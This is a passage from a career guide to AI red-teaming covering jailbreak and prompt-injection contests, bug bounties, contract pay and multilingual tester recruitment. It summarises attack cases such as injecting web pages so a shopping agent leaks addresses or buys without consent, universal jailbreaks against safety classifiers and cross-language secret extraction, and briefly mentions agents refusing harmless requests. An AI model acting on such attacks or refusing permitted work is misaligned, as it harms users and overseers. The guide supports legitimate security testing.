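People without contacts in the field can show their skill by attacking models in public competitions or company bug bounties. A competition runs for a fixed time and pays by rank or by the number of attacks that work, while a bounty may stay open for months. Some people have found work this way, but most entrants win little or no money.

### Timed competitions

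HackAPrompt, an early contest from 2023, borrowed computer security's capture-the-flag format, in which players solve set challenges. According to Learn Prompting's *Announcing HackAPrompt 1.0*, players competed for $37,500 by getting past a series of increasingly strong defences. Learn Prompting later reported that more than 3,000 people submitted over 600,000 prompts. The public exercise at the DEF CON hacker conference that August also suited beginners. In CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, one winner recalls going there to learn as much as possible about attacking AI.

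For the 2025 sequel, Learn Prompting's *HackAPrompt 2.0 x OpenAI* lists a $50,000 pool for attacks on weapons-related safeguards and $60,000 for agents and other targets. Learn Prompting had once advertised $500,000, so entrants should check the prize money again when a contest opens.

The best-documented contests now take place on the Arena, a website that the Pittsburgh security company Gray Swan launched in September 2024. Its first event offered $40,000, according to Dziemian's *Ultimate Jailbreaking Championship 2024*. A much larger one followed in March and April 2025, with money from UK AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* gives the rules.

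Each person registered once and chose a target behaviour, such as getting a shopping agent to buy something without the customer's consent. Gray Swan banned automation, so entrants wrote and submitted every attack by hand. They didn't know which company's model they were attacking. AI judges ruled on each attack immediately, and entrants could appeal to human experts from the British and American institutes. New targets appeared in four waves, so people who joined late still had a chance. Everyone had to keep their attacks private until 30 days after the competition ended.

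Half of the $171,800 went to the leaderboards. Gray Swan divided another $45,000 among successful attacks, set aside $10,000 for people who found agents refusing harmless requests, and paid $100 to each of the first 50 newcomers to succeed. Only the first 15,000 successes counted towards the shared money, and winnings under $100 carried over to a later contest. If 15,000 successes had split one $15,000 pool, each would have been worth $1, and someone with no other winnings would have needed 100 of them to get paid.

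In *Agent Red-Teaming*, Gray Swan's own account, Croft reports that nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times, a success rate of about 3.4%. All 22 models failed at least once.

Gray Swan relaunched the Arena in October 2026 with IPI Black, its largest contest yet, which covers indirect prompt injection. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI put up $300,000 in prizes. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the targets as production agent harnesses, the kind of software customers use. Gray Swan had already run a smaller prompt injection contest six times between late 2025 and August 2026.

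*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) analyses one such contest. Its 464 participants held 271,588 chats with the agents, submitted 67,634 of them for judging and succeeded 8,648 times, an average of about 585 chats and 19 successes each. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that participants found at least one working attack on each of the 13 models.

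These contests now demand more technical skill than the early ones did. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack the leading models, because setting up a test of an agent is harder than fooling a chatbot. He still thinks an undergraduate in a non-technical subject could become fairly competent without years of experience. The new Arena has beginners' challenges and training certificates. Gray Swan's *Proving Ground* offers weekly practice tasks and a public profile listing the skills a person has tried.

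Other companies' contests vary just as much in difficulty. CrowdStrike's *Agents of Chaos* (2026) advertises a game that anyone who can type can play, with $100,000 in prizes. Gray Swan's *Machine-in-the-Middle Challenge* (late 2025) offered the same amount in cash and prizes but also required conventional hacking skills.

### Company bounties

Jailbreaks usually don't earn the largest advertised rewards, and a prompt that just makes ChatGPT swear would earn nothing. *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) reports a top reward of nearly $172,000, but only for exceptional critical flaws.

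OpenAI (2026) launched a separate public bounty for safety problems in March. It accepts, for example, a prompt injection that makes an agent leak a user's private data, if the attack works at least half the time. General jailbreaks are out of scope. The top reward is $7,500, according to *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, and reports must include recommended fixes.

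OpenAI pays more for jailbreaks in private programmes on biological risk. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which opened in April 2026, offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that got the model to answer all five test questions without triggering moderation. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent, moved it to newer models and doubled the reward to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement before starting.

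Anthropic makes a similar division. Its public bounty covers flaws in infrastructure and code, and under its May 2026 rules, jailbreak reports go to an email address instead. For in-scope flaws, researchers must send steps that Anthropic can reproduce and a working proof. If several people find the same flaw, only the first reproducible report earns money. Anthropic has since opened another channel for cyber jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model.

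The main prize can be hard to win, as Anthropic's older programmes show. In 2024, Anthropic invited people to apply for a bounty of up to $15,000 on a new set of safeguards. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months looking for a universal jailbreak, one that would work on all ten forbidden questions, and that none of them succeeded.

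In February 2025 Anthropic put an improved version online for a week and let anyone attack it. Two days in, the company offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Nobody passed every level in the first five days, but four entrants, one of them a team of two, did so after that. Anthropic paid them $55,000, including prizes it hadn't promised.

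### Communities that share jailbreaks

Hobbyists also share jailbreaks on social media and chat servers, with no registration, referee or prize. The best known is the pseudonymous Pliny the Liberator. Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI* describes Pliny's group, BT6, as a collective of 28 hackers committed to radical transparency. Pliny turned down Anthropic's 2025 challenge. HackAPrompt has shared more, publishing every submission to a contest track named after Pliny.

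Newcomers can learn quickly in these groups because other members explain why an attack failed. Kahn reports that Gray Swan's chat server has about 15,000 members, though this figure doesn't show how many people compete.

Publishing a working jailbreak also gives it to people who would misuse it, and a dramatic claim may turn out to be wrong. In June 2026, a researcher announced a jailbreak of Fable 5. Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that Anthropic examined the examples and said that some of the text hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but complete records with the model version and date would have helped outsiders judge for themselves.

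Wyatt Walls, a successful entrant in the 2025 Gray Swan contest, handled publication better. According to Croft, he explained his methods in a public thread on 8 May, two days after the contest's secrecy period ended. The sponsors had by then had a month to study the attacks, and other people could now learn from them.

### Who has found work this way

Some employers ask for people who have jailbroken models. When Trajectory Labs recruited a contractor for an AI security start-up, it wanted Python skills and a track record of successful jailbreaks, according to Effective Altruism's *AI Red Teamer*. Applicants also had to complete a practical challenge and a 30-minute interview. The company also valued experience with coding agents and machine-learning security for a full-time red-teaming job in Berkeley, listed on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*.

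Organisers also recruit from their own leaderboards. In 2025 the ten people with the highest number of successful attacks could skip straight to job interviews at Gray Swan and UK AISI. Croft reports that Gray Swan had hired or contracted more than fourteen Arena winners. One of them, Kameron, who competes as Clovis Mint, made 924 successful attacks in the 2025 contest, tying for the highest total. He became a red-team engineer at Gray Swan while keeping his application security job at the games company Blizzard.

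In March 2025 the security company Pangea ran a $10,000 contest in which players tried to get a chatbot to reveal secret phrases. Hundreds of people from more than 80 countries submitted nearly 330,000 prompts, according to Pangea's *Defending Against Prompt Injection* (2025). Joey Melo won, and Pangea hired him as a red-teaming specialist, according to IT Brew's *Cybersecurity tester Joey Melo wants to break your AI with a prompt* (2025). He is now a principal security researcher at CrowdStrike, which bought Pangea later that year. But SecurityWeek notes that he had already worked as a penetration tester and a senior ethical hacker, so the contest probably helped him change specialism more than it helped him enter the profession.

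Valen Tagliabue is a better example for outsiders. HackAPrompt says he came from psychology, won its 2023 contest and one of Anthropic's 2025 prizes, and now does red-teaming research full-time. But HackAPrompt tells his story to attract new entrants, and it doesn't profile people who entered and found nothing.

These cases show that some people find work this way, but not how often those who try succeed. No organiser appears to have published how many entrants looked for such work and found it. Dividing the fourteen recruits by the 2,000 entrants of the 2025 contest would not give a meaningful success rate, because the fourteen may have come from several contests, some had contracts rather than jobs, and many entrants never wanted to work in the field.

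### What the hours are worth

Suppose someone has a 2% chance of winning a $25,000 bounty and would spend 60 hours trying. The expected prize is $500, or about $8 an hour. If the reward were $50,000, as in OpenAI's current programme, the same odds would give about $17 an hour. To average $50 an hour from the smaller bounty, the person would need a 12% chance of winning.

Even $8 an hour is misleading, because most attempts earn nothing. Fifty such attempts would take 3,000 hours, about a year and a half of full-time work, and still leave a 36% chance of never winning.

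The odds were no better in Anthropic's 2025 demonstration. All $55,000 in prize money went to the four entrants who finished. Divided over the about 3,700 hours spent by the 339 people who passed at least one level, it would have come to roughly $15 an hour, or at most $5.50 counting everyone who tried.

Other contests would also have paid each entrant very little if the prizes had been split equally. The table includes one on hijacking an email assistant, with figures from Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge* (2025).

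| Event | People | Attempts | Prize money | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt 1.0, 2023 | More than 3,000 | More than 600,000 | $37,500 | About $12 |
| Anthropic demonstration, 2025 | 13,960 | More than 800,000 | $55,000 | About $4 |
| Microsoft email contest, results in 2025 | 621 | 370,724 | $10,000 | About $16 |
| Gray Swan agent contest, 2025 | Nearly 2,000 | 1.8 million | $171,800 | About $86 |

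Skilled people have better odds than these averages suggest, and Tagliabue's two wins were probably not luck. Beginners are better off treating the prize as a bonus. If they could earn $40 an hour elsewhere, 60 hours would cost them $2,400, or $1,900 after subtracting the expected $500. That may be a fair price for practice and reputation if they end up with a good public report, but less so if a non-disclosure agreement prevents them from showing anyone their work.

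### What a contest leaves out

A contest gives entrants a question, a target and a rule for success. An entrant can therefore top a leaderboard without ever turning an ambiguous question about risk into a test that others can repeat, which is a skill OpenAI wants in candidates whose main background is in evaluation.

The organisers have to design the experiment. For the prompt injection contest, they gave each participant different false names for the models, so that nobody could start with a favourite or avoid a tough one. OpenAI's o3 joined the spring contest after attackers had practised on other models for weeks, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) warns that this may have inflated its failure rate. An evaluator comparing the models would have to account for that problem, which someone competing for prizes could ignore.

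Contest scoring can also reward luck. In 2025, Gray Swan counted only one success for each person, model and target, so an attack that worked once in a hundred tries scored the same as one that worked every time. Its ban on automation kept the contest fair, but it also kept entrants from demonstrating the automated testing that employers want.

Equal scores also don't mean equal danger. One task in the spring contest was to make a financial assistant argue that cereal is a soup. This broke the assistant's instructions to stay on topic, but it is much less serious than getting an agent to commit fraud.

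In July 2026, Anthropic proposed a draft 0-to-4 scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks. Assessors ask how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily someone could discover it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0, regardless of the other answers. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that gets a model to find the software flaw Log4Shell. This would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, but it would score 0 today because every scanner detects it.

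Contests rarely test writing either, since a judge needs only the conversation.

### Turning a finding into a public report

An entrant can supply much of what a contest leaves out by investigating one finding thoroughly. Suppose they find that a web page can make a shopping agent reveal a customer's address. They should use an invented customer and a test account, and go no further than showing that the flaw exists. Repeating the attack 20 times, each from a fresh start, would show how often it works.

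If the attack works in 14 of 20 tries, the observed rate is 70%, but the 95% interval runs from about 48% to 85%, so the researcher can't quite be confident of meeting OpenAI's 50% rule. Another 20 tries with the same success rate would raise the lower end to about 55%. The researcher should also try the page without the hidden instructions, since an agent that reveals the address anyway has a different fault.

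Anyone who finds a flaw should report it to the company before making it public, through whichever programme covers that kind of flaw. Anthropic asks researchers to wait for its written confirmation before disclosing a vulnerability, and promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows its policy. Contest entrants can't publish until the organiser's secrecy period ends. OpenAI's biological bounties are much more restrictive, because their confidentiality agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Someone who wants a portfolio piece would do better with a different programme.

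The public version should include the usual details of an evaluation write-up, the date, and the company's response, but leave out the text of the working attack and any dangerous output. It should also report failed attempts, because the success rate can depend heavily on which attempts are counted. In the prompt injection contest, attackers succeeded in about 3% of all chats but 13% of those they chose to submit for judging.

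A careful report on a modest flaw could impress an evaluation team more than a high competition rank with no explanation. The researcher can ask the company for permission to quote its reply to the report, which gives employers some confirmation that the finding was real. If the company refuses to let them publish, they can write up a separate experiment on a harmless target, provided it doesn't reveal the confidential technique.

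## Contract and freelance red-teaming

Contract red-teaming pays by the hour or by the finished task, so a tester can earn money even in a week when no attack works. Most 2026 adverts for hourly work offer between $50 and $110 an hour. The number of paid hours is much less certain because the client can usually end a project at any time.

### From the AI company to the tester

Some AI companies hire specialists directly, choosing them by name and paying them for a few days' work on a model before its launch. Most of the GPT-4 testers who spoke to the Financial Times earned about $100 an hour, and each tester worked 10 to 40 hours over several months, so the whole engagement paid about $1,000 to $4,000. OpenAI (2023) later recruited a standing network of experts and told applicants that some might work only five to ten hours a year. With so few hours, this work suits people who already have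 a salary. OpenAI reported in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that it used more than 100 outside red-teamers from 29 countries for GPT-4o. Gillespie and colleagues add that companies sometimes offer experts credits for using their models, job opportunities or bragging rights instead of money.

AI companies also buy red-teaming from specialist firms. OpenAI paid one of them, Haize Labs, to test GPT-4o, according to Sherwood News. Testers may not know who is paying for their work. When Trajectory Labs advertised for a contractor, it named GPT-5, Claude and Gemini as examples of the models to attack, but described the client only as a "stealth" start-up.

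Data platforms recruit on a much larger scale. The best known is Mercor, a San Francisco company that finds professionals to write, grade and test material for AI developers. A single job can involve several companies. In Mercor's *LLM Red Team Specialist* advert, from summer 2026, Mercor finds the candidate, a staffing company called Cincinnatus employs them, and an unnamed "leading AI lab" directs the work. The person hired will soon learn which lab it is, because they work closely with its researchers.

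Freelancers may never learn whose model they are working on. Josh Dzieza's 2026 feature for The Verge follows an out-of-work writer under the pseudonym Katya (it appears at length in Chinese as 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*, 2026). She answered a LinkedIn post from Crossing Hurdles, a company that sent her to Mercor, where an AI interviewer named Melvin asked about her CV. She then joined several hundred people writing questions, model answers and grading criteria for a chatbot. Her managers spoke only of "the client", and nobody told her whose chatbot it was or what the project was for.

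Mercor now tells people in its talent pool that an invitation to a specific project will name the client. That would be an improvement, because testers who don't know the client can't check for conflicts with their other jobs or refuse to help a company they object to.

The public knows even less about these arrangements. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI a score of zero for disclosure about the people who produce its data, because the company does not publish how they are paid, where they live or what protections they have.

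Each intermediary also takes a share of the money. Before ChatGPT's release, OpenAI paid the outsourcing company Sama $12.50 an hour for work in Kenya that involved labelling harmful text. According to LADbible, Sama said its workers could earn $1.46 to $3.74 an hour after tax, or about 12% to 30% of that rate. Sama said the rest covered costs such as benefits, infrastructure, quality checkers and team leaders. These workers labelled text rather than attacking models, but companies can outsource red-teaming to the same kind of vendor.

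A similar gap exists within the United States. HR Grapevine (2025) reports that people who rated and rewrote Google's AI answers earned $28 to $32 an hour if the contractor GlobalLogic hired them directly, and $18 to $22 if they came through a subcontractor.

### What the contract covers

**Qualification.** Applicants to a platform may do a lot of work before they get a project. Under the talent-pool terms in Mercor's *LLM Red Team Specialist* listing, candidates interview and then wait, possibly for several months, for a project that matches their background. Mercor doesn't accept or reject them at this stage, so they can't tell whether to keep waiting. It advises them to join every pool they qualify for. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, workers in five countries said that training and meetings at Outlier, which Scale AI owns, were mostly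 unpaid. METR, by contrast, pays candidates for its work tests.

A fixed fee puts the risk that a task is harder than expected on the tester, who would be protected by an hourly rate. In July 2026, Mercor offered cybersecurity experts $1,750 to $2,150 per completed task. At the lower fee, a task that takes 20 hours pays $87.50 an hour, but if a reviewer sends it back and it takes another 20 hours, the rate is halved. Before accepting, a contractor should find out who decides that a task is complete and whether revisions are paid.

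Trajectory Labs wanted at least 30 hours of work a week. Claru's *AI Safety Red Teamer* (2026) advert lists 15 to 25, in cycles of two to four weeks. A minimum limits what other work the tester can take on, so it is reasonable to ask whether the client guarantees that many hours.

**Confidentiality.** OpenAI warned members of its expert network that projects might remain confidential indefinitely. Its published contract excerpts exempt from confidentiality any information that testers can show they already had, so it helps to keep dated copies of tools written before the project.

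Platforms may also want to monitor the work. Katya had to accept a background check and install monitoring software on her computer. Euronews' *Why should Big Tech know what you’re working on?* (October 2026) covered an accusation that Scale AI had spied on its AI trainers. For anyone with another job, a separate computer is safer because monitoring software could capture that employer's files.

**Ownership.** One of OpenAI's excerpts says either that the tester "retains" the right to use the work for research or that OpenAI "licenses back" that right. The second wording implies that OpenAI owns the work under some of its contracts. A freelancer who adapts their own attack software for a client could lose control of the new version, so the contract should list existing tools and say who owns changes to them.

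**Disturbing material.** Claru expects its testers to handle violence, hate speech and self-harm, and tells them that emotional resilience "is not optional". In a January 2026 advert on hackajob, a recruitment site, Mercor said pay could vary with the type of content. Because the psychological risks are serious, a tester should know which categories of content the work involves, and whether they can refuse any, before agreeing to a rate.

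Mercor's *AI Safety Red Teamer* advert says that projects can be "extended, shortened, or concluded early" depending on needs and performance. Testers are independent contractors, paid weekly for work done. These terms offer no compensation for the remaining weeks if a project ends early.

### Advertised rates

These are advertised rates, so they don't show what anyone earned. The March listing comes from Institute Data's *AI Security Analyst Remote $111/hr* (2026). Two others, Job Bank's *information security analyst* (2026) and *information technology (IT) analyst* (2026), appeared on the Canadian government's vacancies site.

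| Advertised role | Date | Pay | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claru, AI safety red-teamer | 8 February 2026 | Printed as "$6585/hr", presumably $65 to $85 an hour | 15 to 25 hours a week, remote in the EU |
| Mercor, AI red-teamer | 20 March 2026 | $50 to $111 an hour | Full-time or part-time; US, UK or Canada |
| Mercor, AI safety red-teamer | July 2026 | $70 to $84 an hour | Contractor sets the schedule; US and much of Europe |
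| Mercor, cybersecurity expert | 17 July 2026 | $1,750 to $2,150 per task | Contract, remote |
| Mercor, LLM red team specialist | Summer 2026 | $60 to $90 an hour | Employed by Cincinnatus, about 35 hours a week, US |
| Mercor, AI safety expert (English and Swedish) | 9 August 2026 | $48 to $62 an hour | Contract |

Both the top of a pay range and a copy of an advert can be misleading. hackajob's *AI Safety Red Teamer (Train AI Models Part Time!)* repeats the text of Mercor's July advert but gives the pay as up to $400,000 a year. At Mercor's maximum of $84 an hour, a contractor would have to work about 92 hours a week, every week of the year, to earn that much.

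The better-paid jobs also require experience. Mercor's July job required a degree and at least five years of experience in a relevant field, such as cybersecurity, content safety or investigative journalism. Its specialist job required a postgraduate science degree or equivalent research experience, and at least a year in research, security or evaluation. Claru was more flexible and said it had made strong hires from journalism, law and creative writing.

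### What people report earning

Most evidence on actual pay covers data workers in general. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times story, reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That averages about $133 each, less than two hours' pay at $75 an hour. The average covers many occupations and doesn't show how long anyone worked, but it is hard to reconcile with most contractors working full days at the rates in the table.

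*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, describes much worse conditions. It draws on a survey of 160 American data workers and interviews with 15. The median worker earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 over a full year. About two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and about a quarter spent more than eight. Only 30% were paid for time when no tasks were available. A worker with the median pay and hours who also waited eight unpaid hours a week would average less than $12 an hour.

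Only 23% of the survey's respondents had health insurance from their employer, and a quarter relied on public assistance. The 160 respondents may not be typical of the industry, and the organisations behind the survey campaign for better conditions. Many of these workers probably did simpler tasks than a red-teamer with a security background would. Still, a higher pay rate doesn't remove the problem of unpaid waiting.

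The lowest pay estimates come from Outlier workers. After counting unpaid work, a language specialist in Portugal estimated their pay at around $4 an hour, an American worker at less than $5 and a German worker at $7. All three were below the legal minimum wage where the person lived, but three estimates are too few to show typical pay.

### A year of contract work

A red-teamer who earns $75 an hour for 20 paid hours a week, 30 weeks a year, makes $45,000 before tax. If they also spend ten unpaid hours in each of those weeks looking for projects and taking qualification tests, they work 900 hours instead of 600, and their effective rate falls to $50 an hour.

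They would probably have to keep searching during the other 22 weeks too. Ten unpaid hours a week all year would bring the total to 1,120 hours and the effective rate to about $40 an hour. If a client then cancelled an eight-week project and they found no replacement, they would earn $33,000, or about $34 an hour.

Tax and benefits widen the gap with ordinary employment. An American contractor who earns $45,000 and has no deductible expenses would owe about $6,400 in self-employment tax, plus any income tax, because contractors pay both the employer's and the employee's share of payroll taxes. They would also have to arrange their own health insurance and pension.

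A steady job at a lower rate can therefore be worth more. Someone who took the Cincinnatus job at $60 an hour, the bottom of its range, would earn $63,000 plus benefits by working 35 hours a week for the same 30 weeks.

### When a project closes

Katya's first project paused two days after she started, and a supervisor announced a few days later that it was over. She had been saving for the deposit on a flat. Mercor soon offered her another project, and she accepted. The induction call was on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she signed the contract. She worked until she had to sleep because she was afraid this project would disappear too.

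In late 2025, Mercor ended a much larger project called Musen, in which contractors labelled social media videos for $21 an hour. Managers had told them in October to expect work until at least December, according to a Dailymotion video about Forbes' reporting. VnExpress' *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* quotes a contractor who moved to a new project, Nova, and found nearly identical tasks for $5 an hour less. Mercor's head of communications called the contractors' claims "inaccurate".

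Red-teamers have lost work in the same way. Months after Meta bought nearly half of Scale AI, the company emailed a dozen red-team contractors to end their assignments, according to TelecomLive's *‘Your assignment is terminated’*, which cites Business Insider. Scale had already cut about 200 employees and 500 contractors in July 2025, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Lays Off Hundreds After $14.3B Meta Investment*. Testers who do good work can still lose a contract because a client changes its plans or a platform changes owners. Contractors who depend on this income need savings, and probably a second client.

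### Whether it leads anywhere

Contract work helps a career most when other people can find out who did it. OpenAI has publicly listed individuals and firms that tested its models, and several GPT-4 testers spoke to the Financial Times under their own names. But many of them were already academics, lawyers or security researchers, so the work added to reputations they had built elsewhere.

A less established tester may gain more from working closely with a client's researchers than from having a famous client. In the Cincinnatus job, the tester turns model failures into benchmark tasks and discusses them with the lab's researchers, who could later describe the tester's work to another employer even if the tester can't publish it.

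Platform freelancers often have no such referee. They may know their supervisor only as a name in a chat channel, which can disappear along with the project. After the Musen chat group closed, former contractors had to find each other on Reddit. Gillespie and colleagues warn that outsourced red-teaming offers few or no routes to a better job. After a year of it, a freelancer could have nothing to show an evaluation team except the name of a platform.

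Contractors can reduce this problem by agreeing on a CV entry with the client before they sign. For example, the client might let them write that they spent 200 hours testing unreleased language models for cyber misuse, without naming the company. They can also ask whether a named member of staff will confirm the dates and type of work. If the client refuses both, the job has to be worth doing for the money alone. That may be fine for a security engineer who wants extra income, but someone trying to enter the field would do better to limit their contract hours to leave time for a project they can publish.

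## Recruiting red-teamers across languages and cultures

A company that offers a chatbot in Thailand or Kenya needs testers who know how people there talk, joke and insult each other. Gillespie and colleagues point out that staff red-teamers may have little linguistic, cultural or historical training, because their employers don't ask for or reward it. Someone then has to recruit temporary outside testers, often for languages the recruiter can't read.

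### What English-speaking testers miss

Some text is harmful only in certain languages or countries. "Little monkey" is an affectionate name for a baby in some languages but very offensive in Persian. A question about using marijuana is innocent in one country but concerns a crime in another. An English speaker with a translated list of insults would probably miss both problems. The examples come from instructions that the AI company Cohere gave its testers for *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024).

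Dialect can matter within a single language. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which language models assigned speakers of African-American English less prestigious jobs and harsher criminal judgments than speakers of standard American English. The paper also reports interviews with 22 people who build or use red-teaming datasets, and concludes that their way of thinking about risk leads them to overlook who the user is and the context they are in.

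Translating prompts can introduce new errors. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by government bodies from eight countries and the European Union. Machine translations into Cantonese repeatedly switched to Mandarin, and English names left in translated prompts mixed the languages unnaturally. The Canadian team translated its prompts for Hong Kong but judged the answers by the laws and customs of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, which made some of the prompts invalid.

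Real users mix languages and scripts in their own way. Darshini Ramiah of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) warns in GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* that safeguards that look robust in English can fail when people switch script or use local slang. Cohere's Hindi-speaking testers typed in Latin letters, but the researchers converted the prompts to Hindi script before their experiments, so the experiments didn't cover the way the testers had written.

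An early benchmark, *All Languages Matter* (2023), found a significant safety gap between English and other languages. The joint test found a smaller, less consistent gap. Singapore ran two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, on more than 6,000 newly translated prompts, and human graders judged an average of 85% of one model's answers acceptable and 74% of the other's. Most languages did slightly worse than English. The acceptable rate against jailbreaks fell to about 50% for Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili on at least one model. But English did worse on privacy than the best of the other languages, by about 8% on one model and 14% on the other, so a recruiter shouldn't treat English as a safe baseline. Both models are now old, and the figures come from single runs with few graders.

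A newer exercise in Singapore also found that the gap depends on the type of attack. In January 2026, more than 80 people from 14 countries tried to extract secrets from seven simulated apps, first built in English and then localised. According to IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026), attempts that used unusual spellings or encodings succeeded 22% of the time in English and 53% in the regional languages. Attempts whose wording hid their intent succeeded 48% of the time in English and 59% in the regional languages. Reframing the app's task worked about equally well in both, while social or cultural pressure worked better in English (38% against 26%). The apps ran on two mid-sized open models, so the rates may not apply to the leading chatbots.

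According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), one participant needed over an hour and 58 techniques to extract a secret from an app in English, but got it from the same app immediately with a simple question in Khmer. Vietnamese testers who had solved their easy challenges within half an hour had much less success when they tried Vietnamese prompts on apps in other languages, such as Malay. Testers who work in one language are therefore a poor substitute for testers who work in a neighbouring country's language.

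### Choosing the languages and harms

A recruiter should first work out who will use the product, because knowing their language may not be enough to identify them. For example, Malay speakers in Malaysia, Singapore and Brunei live under different laws.

A standard list of harms makes languages easier to compare, but a local list can include problems that people at head office don't know about. Singapore's first challenge, in late 2024, used both. IMDA ran it with Humane Intelligence, an American nonprofit that organises public AI tests, and *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) calls it one of the largest public exercises of its kind. Participants started with nine categories, drawn mainly from an American benchmark. They had to supply at least ten examples of bias in English and their own languages, then voted on which categories mattered most in their own countries.

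IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) shows how local knowledge changed that starting list. Indian participants added caste and ranked it first, and Vietnamese participants said that age prejudice in their country tends to be against the young. South Koreans added physical appearance and explained that stereotypes about regions and gender were tied to assumptions about how people vote. The organisers settled on four shared categories and a fifth for local problems. In the regional languages, graders upheld 77% of the findings in the fifth category, a higher share than in any other category, and a list needs changing if testers keep filing their best findings under "other".

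### Finding and screening people

Universities and research institutes are the quickest source of red-teamers. University of Tokyo (2024) reports that Japan's six participants came from two universities, a research centre, the government's AI safety institute and an industry association. For the 2026 challenge, IMDA asked a partner institute in each country to nominate five people.

Institutes can vouch for their nominees, but they tend to know educated people in large cities. Civil society groups can reach migrants, religious minorities or others who experience the harm themselves, though the groups may reasonably want a say in how the company uses the results. Freelance platforms are fast and handle payment, but the recruiter may learn little about who is behind an account. Using two of these sources for each language reduces the risk that everyone in the pool knows the same slang and stereotypes.

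Some places on a red team will be hard to fill. Google DeepMind's STAR project, which ran in January 2024, sought an even spread of genders and ethnic groups, but Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) report in *STAR* that they couldn't recruit enough non-binary people, Asian men or Hispanic men. Reporting such a gap is better than filling it with whoever is available.

A native speaker who left the country twenty years ago may not know what teenagers there now find insulting. Cohere asked its testers to name their dialect, use only alphabets they knew well and translate their prompts without Google Translate. A recruiter could also pay candidates to take a half-hour test in which they rewrite a stiffly translated message as a teenager and a shopkeeper might type it, explain a few words whose offensiveness depends on the speaker, and grade five borderline answers with reasons. A second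 speaker of the language should mark the test, since the recruiter can't. The screening has failed if every submission is written in textbook language.

Requiring good English, as IMDA did in 2026, makes a project easier to run but excludes many of the people who will use the product only in their own language. A project can include them by having a bilingual coordinator write up their findings.

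### Training and pay

Experts in culture often know little about AI. Before the 2024 challenge, the organisers gave participants time on the testing platform and showed them good and bad prompts, so that they would ask questions an ordinary user might ask. Some testers still wrote prompts that forced a model to choose which of two groups was more likely to commit a crime. IMDA suspected that the model was picking the group named first, which testers could check by swapping the names. A practice round of ten prompts should expose such mistakes before the paid hours run out.

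Online testing saves on travel but may produce fewer findings per tester. The half-day event in Singapore brought together 54 people, apparently including one grader from each of the nine countries, and yielded about 30 upheld findings per tester. In the online round that December, 308 people had twelve days and produced about six each. Graders upheld roughly 60% of submissions in both rounds, so the online testers were apparently just as accurate but did less testing.

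STAR paid testers for their time, following local living-wage standards, so that they had no reason to rush. Weidinger and colleagues warn that rewarding easily identified harms can lead testers to focus on the same weaknesses. The 2026 Singapore challenge offered only token prizes, which suit invited researchers with salaries better than freelancers.

A recruiter hiring in both rich and poor countries can pay one hourly rate everywhere or adjust it to local wages. Adjusting the rate lets the budget cover more work, but two people doing the same work for the same company then earn different amounts, and testers are likely to tell each other what they earn. One rate for each task is easier to defend, with increases where it falls below what local professionals earn. If testers in one country drop out or start sending hurried work, the rate there may be too low.

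### When graders disagree

IMDA found grading the hardest part of its 2024 project. In one case, a man from the Indian state of Bihar asked for help finding a partner, and the model suggested cities in Bihar. A tester flagged this as a failure to include other regions, but many Indians look for a partner from a similar background. Graders had to label each answer harmful or not harmful, and some would have preferred a scale.

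The choice of graders also affects the project's best-known result. Graders upheld 67% of the flagged answers in regional languages and 49% of those in English, which IMDA takes as a sign of weaker safeguards outside English. But people affiliated with IMDA graded the English answers at the live event, while a native speaker appointed for each country graded the rest. Some of the gap could therefore come from differences in how strictly they graded. Having the same bilingual people grade both would remove this problem.

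STAR provides the best evidence on which graders judge differently. Its 225 testers held 8,360 conversations in English, trying to make a model break a particular rule. When the target was hate speech or stereotypes about a group, graders from that group judged that the model had broken the rule in 45% of cases. Weidinger and colleagues put the figure for other graders at 30% in their text but 39% in their results table, and the separate figures for the two harms fit 39% better. The difference between the two sets of graders was clear for hate speech (50% against 41%) but could easily be chance for stereotypes (44% against 41%).

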